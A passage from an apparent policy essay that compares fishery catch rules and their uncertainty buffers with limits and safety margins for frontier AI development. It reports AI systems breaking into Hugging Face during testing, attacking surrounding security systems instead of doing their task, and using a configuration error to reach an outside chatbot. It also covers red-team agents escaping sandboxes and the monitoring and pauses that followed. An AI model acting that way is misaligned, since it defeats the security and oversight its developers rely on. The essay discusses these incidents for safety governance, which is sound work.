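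US guidelines now allow something similar. A regional fishery council can phase in a lower catch limit over up to three years, but the catch may not exceed the overfishing limit in any of those years, a ceiling that Canada's rule did not have. The overfishing limit is the catch from fishing at the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch in the long run.

### The American buffer for uncertainty

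A 2006 law required US councils to set annual catch limits for the stocks they manage, and the guidelines that followed told them to allow for scientific uncertainty. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages groundfish off California, Oregon and Washington, does this with a formula:

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

Here σ (sigma) measures the typical size of the error in the estimate, on a logarithmic scale. The council chooses the chance of overfishing it is willing to accept, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with that much probability below it. An accepted chance of 50% makes z zero, so there is no buffer. The Pacific council may accept at most a 45% chance, which makes z −0.126. If σ is 0.36, the permitted catch is the estimated limit multiplied by exp(−0.126 × 0.36), or 0.956. Accepting a 40% chance instead would lower the permitted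 catch to 0.913 of the estimated limit.

The value of 0.36 comes from Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. They used 81 assessments of 17 Pacific stocks to measure how far successive assessments of the same stock disagreed about the same years. Scientists had assessed Pacific whiting 15 times, and their estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 million to 5.9 million tonnes.

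If three assessments put a stock at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes, the natural logarithms of those figures differ from their average by −0.223, 0 and 0.223. Squaring these differences, adding them, dividing by two (one less than the number of assessments) and taking the square root gives a σ of 0.223. Pooling all 17 stocks gave 0.358, which the council's scientists rounded to 0.36.

Ralston and colleagues also compared the models' stated errors with the variation between successive assessments of the same stock. On average, the latest assessment of each stock gave a standard error of 18% of the biomass, but the variation between assessments was about 37%. For shortspine thornyhead, a deepwater rockfish, the model's stated error was only 9%, the joint lowest of any stock, but the estimates varied the most between assessments, with a σ of 0.92.

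They called 0.36 a lower bound because it covers errors in estimating the current stock but not errors in forecasting its future size or choosing the fishing rate. For stocks with poorer data, the council used assumed rather than measured values of 0.72 and 1.44, two and four times the original figure.

Later estimates were higher. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*, first repeated the old method with newer assessments and got 0.389. They then projected each assessment forward and compared the resulting overfishing limits, because councils use those limits. This gave 0.533, or 0.485 when they allowed for random variation in the number of young fish.

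Another paper, *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019), supported increasing σ as an assessment ages. According to a Pacific Fishery Management Council staff report (2025), the council adopted both changes in 2019 for catches from 2021. The staff found no other US council that formally increases σ with age. For the poorest data, σ is now 2.0, which reduces the catch by 22% at a 45% chance.

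The limits for widow rockfish in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) show the effect of an assessment's age. Under the default rule, the permitted catch is 6.5% below the overfishing limit in 2027 and 7.0% below in 2028. With a 45% chance of overfishing, those cuts imply σ values of about 0.54 and 0.58.

### Why the buffer does not cover bias

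All these versions of σ measure how far assessments disagree with each other, so an error that every assessment shares does not increase the buffer. If the three invented assessments above had each been 67% too high, they would have given 134, 167 and 209 instead of 80, 100 and 125, but σ would be the same because the gaps between their logarithms would not change.

Suppose the true overfishing limit is 100,000 tonnes and the assessment overestimates it by 67%. If past assessments also overestimated by 67%, Mohn's rho is 0.67.

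| Method | Permitted catch (tonnes) | Compared with the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use the estimate as it is | 167,000 | 1.67 |
| Apply the buffer only | 160,000 | 1.60 |
| Divide by 1 + rho only | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| Divide by 1 + rho, then apply the buffer | 95,600 | 0.956 |

The council would believe it was accepting a 45% chance of overfishing, but with σ at 0.36 and this bias, the real chance would be about 90%. To bring the catch down to the true limit with the buffer alone, it would have to set the nominal chance at 8%.

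Much smaller biases matter too. An overestimate of 5% uses up the whole buffer, and one of 11.5% raises the real chance of overfishing from 45% to 57%. Edgar and colleagues found an average bias of 11.5%, though for depletion, not for overfishing limits. The buffer is designed for an estimate that is right on average, so bias has to be corrected before the buffer is applied.

Sablefish off the Pacific coast show how small the buffer is beside an actual revision. For 2025, the permitted catch was 6.5% below an overfishing limit of 39,085 tonnes. The overfishing limit for 2027 is 14,935 tonnes, a fall of 62%. Part of that may be a real decline in the stock, but no buffer of 6.5% could have absorbed it. (The council's own comparison shows the northern sablefish catch limit falling by 161.7%, because it divides the change by the new limit instead of the old one.)

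Froese and Pauly want agencies that seriously doubt a model to use its lower confidence limit. With σ at 0.36, the lower end of a 95% range is 0.49 times the estimate. If the estimate were 67% too high, that lower limit would still be below the true value, at 0.82 of it (0.49 × 1.67). But using it would also roughly halve the permitted catch of a stock that scientists had assessed correctly.

Dividing the estimate by 1 + rho has fewer drawbacks when the bias is steady, though it would have made the 2025 estimate of northern cod worse. At a minimum, an agency can publish whether it made the correction. A New England presentation, *Groundfish PDT report to SSC* (2026), has a line for this in its summary of white hake, for which no correction was made.

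A catch rule can set too high a limit when it uses an estimate that scientists already distrust, as a recent Canadian case shows. Cod off southern Newfoundland are a separate stock from northern cod and are deep in the Critical Zone. Their rebuilding plan applies a low, fixed fishing rate to the estimated stock. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), this formula gives a maximum catch of 1,465 tonnes for 2026, 17% more than the previous limit. The same document reports that new assessments have repeatedly lowered earlier estimates of the stock, that this will probably continue, and that catching 1,465 tonnes would be expected to exceed the plan's own maximum fishing rate.

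The immediate danger was small, because boats had landed only about 620 tonnes in the 2024–25 season and the government could set a lower limit. The scientists advised keeping catches as low as possible, but they had to argue against the agreed formula's output. Rules are meant to avoid having that kind of argument every year. A rule that included the correction would have given a lower number.

### Testing a rule by simulation

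Scientists can't test a catch rule on a real stock for 30 years before adopting it, so they test it on simulated stocks, a method called management strategy evaluation. They build several versions of the stock, which differ in uncertain features such as the natural death rate or how many young a small stock produces. For each version, the computer generates data with the kinds of errors found in real data. An assessment estimates the state of the stock from these data, the rule uses the assessment to set a catch, and a simulated fleet takes that catch from the simulated stock. This cycle repeats over simulated decades, and scientists usually run the whole simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different random errors. They then score each rule on how often the stock collapsed, how much fish the fleet landed and how sharply the quota changed from year to year.

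A much simpler calculation illustrates the results. Suppose a stock of size B grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where K is its size without fishing and r is its maximum growth rate. The largest sustainable catch comes from a stock of K/2, which is BMSY, fished at a rate of r/2. If the actual fishing rate is k times that target, the stock settles at (2 − k) times BMSY and the catch at k(2 − k) times the maximum.

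The next table shows how several rules perform when the assessment is accurate and when it is always 67% too high. The first figure in each cell is the level at which the stock settles, as a percentage of BMSY, and the second is the catch, as a percentage of the maximum. The calculation assumes that the zone boundaries are in the right place.

| Rule | Accurate assessment: stock, catch | Assessment 67% too high: stock, catch |
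|---|---|---|
| Fixed target rate | 100, 100 | 33, 55 |
| Fixed rate with 0.956 buffer | 104, 100 | 40, 64 |
| Three-zone rule | 100, 100 | 46, 71 |
| Fixed rate, estimate divided by 1.67 | 140, 84 | 100, 100 |
| Fixed rate, lower 95% limit | 151, 74 | 118, 97 |

The three-zone rule magnifies a single year's error, but over many years it does better than a fixed rate because catches fall as the stock shrinks. If the assessment were always double the true stock size, a fixed rate would eventually wipe out the stock, while the three-zone rule would hold it at about 36% of BMSY, still just below the limit. With the 67% error, the stock would be at 46% of BMSY, but managers would think it was at 77%, close to the Healthy Zone.

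Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist reduces the long-run catch by 16%, while failing to correct for a real bias of 67% reduces it by 45% under a fixed rate and leaves the stock below the limit. This comparison favours correction, but it is too simple to settle what any fishery should do, because it leaves out bad years, changes in natural deaths and the income crews lose while a stock rebuilds.

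#### Southern bluefin tuna

The International Whaling Commission developed one of the earliest tested procedures for setting catch limits. It calculates a range of possible limits and, as Ralston and colleagues note, sets the limit near the 40th percentile, below the median. But the commission has never used it to set a commercial catch, because its ban on commercial whaling is still in force.

A rule of this kind has been used for southern bluefin tuna, which several countries catch in the southern oceans. By 2011 the spawning stock had fallen to about 5% of its unfished size. That year the commission that manages the fishery adopted a rule it had tested on many simulated stocks, including some in which catch rates exaggerated the number of fish because the fleets had become more efficient. The rule used longline catch rates and an aerial survey of young tuna to set the quota for three years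 at a time, and it limited each change to 3,000 tonnes. It was designed to give the stock a 70% chance of recovering to 20% of its unfished size by 2035.

The 2020 assessment found that the stock had already reached 20%, and the 2023 assessment put it at 23%. Over the same period the quota rose from about 9,400 tonnes to 20,600. The evidence for the recovery includes genetics as well as catch rates. Scientists estimate the number of adults by counting how often a young fish in their samples is the offspring of an adult they also sampled.

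The rule was not the only reason the stock recovered. The commission had already cut quotas sharply before 2011, after investigators found evidence of large unreported catches, and the stock produced several good generations of young. But the rule allowed the quota to grow while keeping it from rising faster than the stock recovered, and the member countries largely kept to it.

A simulation protects only against the problems that somebody thought to include. The rule for southern Newfoundland cod had also been tested in simulations, but none of them covered catches from a stock below 40% of its limit. In 2025, scientists corrected the fish weights they used, and the estimated stock dropped to 40% of the limit. Nobody knows how the rule performs below that level, and the department's scientists have recommended a review of the whole plan.

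### Whether the rules reduced overfishing

On the US Pacific coast, the council set about 40 catch limits a year from 2011 to 2024, and fleets exceeded a limit only six times, or about 1% of the limits set. In two of those cases, the limit was far below what scientists considered safe. Most of the stocks that were overfished in 2011 had recovered by 2017. The council's own staff reported both the catch record and the recoveries. The catch record doesn't show whether the limits were right.

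The wider evidence is encouraging but open to dispute. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Hilborn and colleagues found that assessed stocks were growing on average and did better where management was more intensive. Places with strict rules also tend to have better surveys and enforcement, so the effect of a formula is hard to isolate. Froese and Pauly also suspect that phantom recoveries distorted the results of studies like this one. The same doubt applies to the results from the Pacific coast.

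Canada's record is weaker. Oceana Canada's *Meeting Canada's Fishery Sustainability Obligations* (2026) reports that 35% of stocks were in the Healthy Zone in 2017, and *Fisheries rebuilding success indicators* (Schijns and Rangeley, 2024) put the share at just over a third in 2024. In both years, the status of about another third was unknown. These figures come from a campaign group, and they don't show that the three-zone rule fails when it is used. Many stocks lack the reference points needed to use it. Oceana Canada's *Fisheries Rebuilding Success Indicators 2025* (2025) found that a third of stocks still had no limit reference point and about half had no upper one, 16 years after the government adopted the policy.

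Governments can also ignore the result. For 2026, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments, recommended catching no cod from the Northern Shelf, which includes the North Sea. The stock has three parts that mix for most of the year, and the southern part has been below its critical level since 2017. According to *For Cod's Sake* (Pramuk, 2025), an article for the campaign group Oceana, the UK, the EU and Norway agreed on a catch of 14,034 tonnes. A zero catch would have caused real difficulty by also restricting boats that take cod while fishing for other species. But a rule can't prevent overfishing if ministers may set it aside whenever it requires a large cut.

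### What caution costs

The buffers reduce the catch only slightly. In the simple calculation above, a buffer of 0.956 on an accurate assessment lowers the long-run catch by only 0.2%, because the stock grows slightly larger. The short-run loss is 4.4%, but only if the boats would otherwise have caught their full limit. Boats on the Pacific coast seldom catch their full limit. In 2024 no stock's catch reached 90% of its limit, and for 45% of stocks the catch was below a quarter of the limit.

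Different species swim together, so a boat that reaches its limit for a scarce rockfish may have to stop fishing for several plentiful ones. In 2015 a single haul of canary rockfish put one vessel so far over its quota that it could not fish in that part of the fishery until 2017. A new assessment in 2015 had already led to higher limits, but these took effect only in 2017, because the council can lower limits halfway through its two-year cycle but generally can't raise them. This rule protects the fish when an estimate was too high, but it costs crews money when the estimate was too low.

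New assessments reduce catch limits much more than buffers do. A US government notice on govinfo shows that, after new assessments in 2023, catch limits fell between 2024 and 2025 by 60% for shortspine thornyhead, 56% for canary rockfish and 28% for petrale sole. The increase in σ since 2021 also contributed to lower limits, but staff found that recent assessments had offset much of its effect for some stocks, because each new assessment resets σ to its starting value. The fishing industry and the council's advisers say the groundfish fishery is in crisis.

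It is harder to establish how many job losses the rules have caused, because crews also lose work when prices fall, fish move or past overfishing has left fewer fish to catch. In April 2026 the council recommended reviewing the socio-economic analyses behind its decisions to see how to improve them.

These losses create pressure to shrink the buffer. In 2025 the council's staff examined a proposal to raise the maximum accepted chance of overfishing from 45% to 49.9%, which would leave a buffer of about 0.1% for a well-studied stock. The North Pacific council already allows 49%, while several other councils allow 40% or less.

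An industry advisory panel also resisted a change in the other direction. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), the panel opposed a revised formula that increased σ for two rockfish with high natural death rates, partly because the council's published procedures did not clearly set out the formula. This procedural complaint is fair, because a rule that scientists can change between meetings loses some of its value as an agreement made in advance, even if the change is an improvement.

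Widow rockfish show how strong the pressure for higher catches can be. After a new assessment, the default rule cut the limit from 11,237 tonnes in 2025 to 4,596 in 2027. A meeting summary, *November 15-19, 2025* (2025), reports that the Pacific Fishery Management Council asked scientists to examine a more gradual reduction, to 8,842 tonnes in 2027 and 7,958 in 2028. This option resembled Canada's 50 percent rule, and its 2027 catch was 80% above the default overfishing limit of 4,916 tonnes.

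The council's scientists later recommended a constant overfishing limit of 6,239 tonnes for another option. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *April 8-12, 2026* (2026), the permitted catch under this option is 6,238 tonnes, one tonne below that limit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* (2026) lists the same figure for both years. This catch is still 44% less than in 2025, and the overfishing limit ruled out the gentler cut. But one tonne leaves practically no room for error, so the chance of overfishing is about 50% even if the new assessment has no bias.

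## Setting AI limits that allow for wrong assessments

A catch rule works because people agree on it before they see the estimate. AI developers could use the same kind of rule. Some already have parts of one, but most of them lack a stated margin for error.

### What takes the place of the catch

A fisheries minister limits only the tonnes of fish landed, but an AI developer makes at least four decisions that can each cause harm: whether to continue training, whether to let staff use the model, whether to release it, and who gets full access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while still being tested, so a rule that covers only release would start too late. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level.

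The limit can be a level of ability or a level of risk. Risk matters more, but it depends on the safeguards and the users as well as on ability, and nobody can measure it directly. Ability is easier to test, so developers mostly set limits on ability and then argue in a risk report that their safeguards are good enough. Together, the test results and the risk report serve the same purpose as the stock estimate in a fishery.

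An AI rule has to state beforehand what evidence would be enough to end a restriction. A catch rule doesn't need to, because the cod stock may recover to above its limit while boats stay in port. A model's ability doesn't shrink while the developer waits, so the restriction can end only when the safeguards improve or new evidence shows that the limit was in the wrong place.

Some researchers would limit computing power instead, which is closer to counting tonnes of fish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and then shift computing power away from making models more capable. In its example, the share used for research on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%. Companies would have a reason to relabel such research, much as a crew might leave discarded fish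 out of its logbook. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful cases against the limit.

### A worked margin

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Its models' abilities double between one round of tests and the next. When it retests old models with better tools, it typically finds 1.5 times the task length it first measured. (All these numbers are invented.) The developer should act when a test result reaches

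limit / (growth between tests × retest factor) = 40 / (2 × 1.5) = 13.3 hours

A model that scores 13.3 hours can actually manage about 20, and its successor will manage 40 by the next round. If the developer waited for a score of 40, the true figure would be between 60 and 120 hours by the time it acted.

Multiplying by the retest factor is equivalent to dividing by 1 + rho. If first results are typically two thirds of later ones, rho is −0.33, so the retest factor is 1/0.67, or about 1.5.

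Testing twice as often would cut the growth between tests from 2x to 1.41x and raise the action level to about 19 hours. But testing even more often could not raise it above 26.7 hours, because the tests would still understate the model's ability by the same factor.

Growth can also speed up. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyzes the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. If progress were four times as fast as usual, the developer in the example would see four doublings between tests instead of one, and the action level would fall to 1.7 hours. The jump may not have lasted, since Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the earlier trend.

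Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, had a margin of this kind. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. It aimed to set its warning level low enough that a model would need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. This gap was meant to let training continue safely during the tests. It allowed for growth in the models' abilities, but the policy had no separate margin for tests that understate those abilities.

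### If nobody knows the retest factor

Developers rarely publish retests of old models, so the factor of 1.5 is the least well-supported number in the example. The next table shows how much the result depends on it. The last two rows use gains from the scaffolds described earlier. Those gains were in the speed of code and the share of software flaws exploited, not in task length, so they show only how widely the factor might vary.

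| Retest factor | Basis | Action level (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first test found everything | 20 |
| 1.5 | The invented record above | 13.3 |
| 2 | Roughly Claude Opus 4.6's gain on chip code | 10 |
| 14 | GPT-4 Turbo's gain on memory flaws | 1.4 |

OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face break-in showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Coming from him, this is good evidence that the factor was above 1, but it does not show how far above.

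Even a developer with a good record should not use the typical factor alone, because about half of its models will need a larger one. Suppose the factors vary around 1.5 as much as Pacific fish assessments vary around each other, with a σ of 0.36. To cover 95% of models, the developer would need a factor of about 2.7, which would put the action level at 7.4 hours. This larger factor corrects for bias and adds a buffer for uncertainty, as a good catch rule does.

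A developer with no record could treat the whole range as a cautious zone. It would carry on below 1.4 hours and apply the full safeguards from 20 hours. Between those limits, it would apply temporary safeguards and retest an old model as soon as possible, because even one retest would be more useful than further argument about the right factor.

### The EU's safety margins

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring this calculation. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define levels of risk in advance and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that don't bring out the model's full abilities, safeguards that fail, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

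The first two of these are the growth and retest factors in the example. The last requires the kind of record that hardly exists yet for AI. The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin. Each developer makes its own judgement under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, so two developers could comply with very different margins.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU compliance. It overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who finds a margin in one should check whether it also applies in the other.

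### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but the company could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI used the same standard, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

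This approach needs no retest factor. The developer acts unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold, so poor tests lead to more caution, whereas under an ordinary threshold they lead to less. The drawback is that some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need.

The weakness is that "rule out" has no number attached, so the decision can depend on softer evidence such as Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under the existing safeguards. But he thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was "breaking down" and could not be trusted to give the right answer for the next major model.

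### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company cut off staff access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had not caught. The company built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

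The August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the early results from Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. During this time it isolated its research systems from one another and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

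Part of OpenAI's evidence was a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. But in the AISI simulations mentioned earlier, Astra attacked more often than Sol. The two tests used different situations, so both results could be right. Still, a developer that lifts a restriction because of its own test should explain why an outside test had the opposite result.

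The second pause began on 20 September. A model in training had used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about two and a half hours. In August the company had told its teams to pause work after any likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this breach counted as critical, the company missed its own deadline.

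OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, it had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could have checked that condition. Before resuming, OpenAI took the more concrete step of having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and messages between tasks that should have been isolated.

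During the same pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had not published a bar for this kind of behaviour that would let readers judge how far short the model fell.

In November OpenAI described a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the order. OpenAI relies on layers of protection to limit the damage if one of them fails. These layers are also a kind of margin, but they work only if the same mistake does not defeat several at once.

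Anthropic looked at similar dangers that August and decided not to pause. It argued that developers did not need to pause if they followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the two companies published their limits and margins, readers could tell whether they disagreed about the danger or only about how much of it to accept.

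### Measuring progress in order to pace it

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that take effect before a model is finished. They would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to train a model below a given loss until the company had reached a stated milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

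In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He supports shared measures and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he cautions that loss has drawbacks that a full system of limits would have to compensate for. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. This makes it steadier than a test score, because nobody has to elicit a good performance with prompts or tools, but it also means that two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they break into computers. A limit on loss would therefore need little margin for elicitation but a large one for everything the model learns in later training.

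Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At that rate of growth, anyone who set a 50% limit in February and tested every six months would have had to act when the share was still below 2%, because it could pass the limit before the next test. A share can't keep growing that fast, since it can't exceed 100%, but the example shows how quickly a half-yearly test can go out of date.

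The next table compares these arrangements. None of them has a published numerical margin like the one in the worked example.

| Arrangement | Trigger fixed in advance? | Margin | Who can override it | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but each developer chooses it | Required, size left open | The developer, under AI Office supervision | A finding that the risk is acceptable |
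| Anthropic's 2025 safeguards | Yes, in words | Acts when it can't rule out danger | Anthropic | Evidence that the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, in words | No number | Company leaders, with board oversight | Safeguards judged sufficient |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly | No number | OpenAI | New security and monitoring, then a judgement |
| OpenAI's September pause | No, it followed a breach | No number | OpenAI | Confidence in added safeguards |
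| OpenAI's November reviews | Yes, before each stage | Layers of protection | OpenAI, with board oversight | Passing the review |
| Pachocki's loss limits (proposed) | Yes | Not settled | Each company | A milestone in understanding and monitoring |

### Changing the limit as a model approaches it

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework 11 days after first saying that Astra might have reached the highest level. Its reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that models were now reaching thresholds set mostly in 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The changes it announced that day made its rules stricter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but told Axios that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

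Other revisions have loosened the rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards, but it also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions help, but the least careful company can still influence everyone else's limit.

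Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before applying it to Opus 4. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated theft by the company's own staff. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, welcomed the safeguards but objected to lowering a requirement just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic later justified dropping its commitment to pause on different grounds, arguing that one company could not sensibly bind itself to rules the rest of the industry might ignore.

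A developer learns a lot as its models approach a limit, so revising the limit at that point does not prove bad faith. Honest revisions would be easier to recognise if the developer published the model's status under both the old limit and the new one, as the Canadian department could have done more prominently for northern cod. Suppose a model scores 15 hours and the developer raises its action level from 13.3 hours to 20. The report should state that the model is at 113% of the old level and 75% of the new one. It should also give the dates of the change and the test result, and the evidence for the new level. The developer should keep reporting both figures for at least the next few models, and do the same when it makes a limit stricter.

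### The case against precautionary limits

If assessments are unreliable, margins calculated from them will be unreliable too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer an approach that depends less on assessing models correctly. They argue that the danger depends mainly on how people use AI, not on what a model can do in a test. They therefore want society to invest in resilience, such as better computer security, which protects against a model whether or not anyone assessed it properly. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few groups is fragile, because everyone else is unprepared if it gets out.

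In a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience a separate priority because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. They estimated that models with downloadable weights were 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. A limit on the leading companies may therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by months but not prevent it permanently.

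Limits also have drawbacks. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its developers have since released a fix. Keeping such models from defenders would leave more flaws for attackers to find. OpenAI expected the safeguards on Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including computer security work. Bengio and colleagues warned in their February report that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

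Rivals may not stop either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does support a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this limit as one of five principles for legislation. Sam Altman has raised the idea of a joint pause with OpenAI's competitors, but in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought they might struggle to agree.

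Finally, a limit can apply to the wrong quantity. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Some of these models were ahead of all earlier ones. A limit on training compute at that threshold would have missed them, just as a limit on the number of boats fails when each boat gets better at catching fish.

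The argument about resilience is the most persuasive of these, but resilience takes time to build. The Singapore statement reports that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Somebody has to fix those flaws before attackers get similar models, and a few months' delay could make a large difference. This is a reason for a temporary limit with a plan for using the time, but not for an indefinite limit.

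Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer the objection about rivals by arguing that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. This is plausible, but they do not claim it would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would gain only about a year, and they doubt that this would be enough. The objection about rivals is therefore a strong one against a long halt by one company, but much weaker against filters, monitoring or a two-week pause.

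These drawbacks are a reason to use different margins for different responses. Extra monitoring takes few resources and is easy to remove, so a developer can start it at a low score, perhaps 7 hours in the worked example. It might restrict access at 13 hours and stop training at 20. The developer then has some early protection if the assessment is too reassuring, without losing much if it is too alarming.

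### Testing an AI rule by simulation

To test an AI rule as fisheries scientists test catch rules, researchers would need several simulated histories of AI progress, some steady and some with sudden jumps. They would also need simulated tests with realistic faults, such as failing to bring out a model's full abilities, being too easy to distinguish between strong models, and being recognised by models that then behave better. Simulated developers should respond to the rule as real ones might, for example by relabelling research or training models just below the limit. Researchers would then score each rule on how often a model exceeded the limit without safeguards and how long the rule delayed harmless models.

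Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap would delay progress by a year. Their estimate does not cover how a rule performs when the measurements are wrong.

A simple calculation based on the earlier example shows what such a test could reveal. In that example, ability doubles between tests, and first results are too low by a factor that varies around 1.5 with a σ of 0.36. The calculation assumes that each developer's error stays the same across tests and that safeguards start as soon as a score reaches the action level.

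| Action level (hours) | Chance that true ability passes 40 hours first | Typical true ability when safeguards start (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 85 |
| 20 | 56% | 42 |
| 13.3 | 20% | 28 |
| 7.4 | 1% | 16 |

Without a margin, the developer almost always acts too late. Allowing only for growth still fails more than half the time. Lowering the action level from 13.3 to 7.4 hours removes nearly all the remaining failures, but the safeguards start almost one test interval earlier. If tests are six months apart, that means about five more months of restrictions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the restrictions are and how bad it would be to pass the limit, and a fuller simulation would have to include estimates of both.

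The results also depend heavily on the factor of 1.5. If first results were typically too low by a factor of 3, an action level of 13.3 hours would fail about 80% of the time, and the developer would not find out until someone retested an old model.

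## Organising independent assessment

A developer that underestimates how much its tests miss won't find out by repeating them. An outside reviewer has to check the assessment, with enough data to judge it and enough standing that the developer or minister must respond. Outsiders reviewed the northern cod assessments three times before the fishery closed. They were right about the overfishing, but the fleet kept fishing at about twice the target rate.

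### Three reviews of the cod assessments

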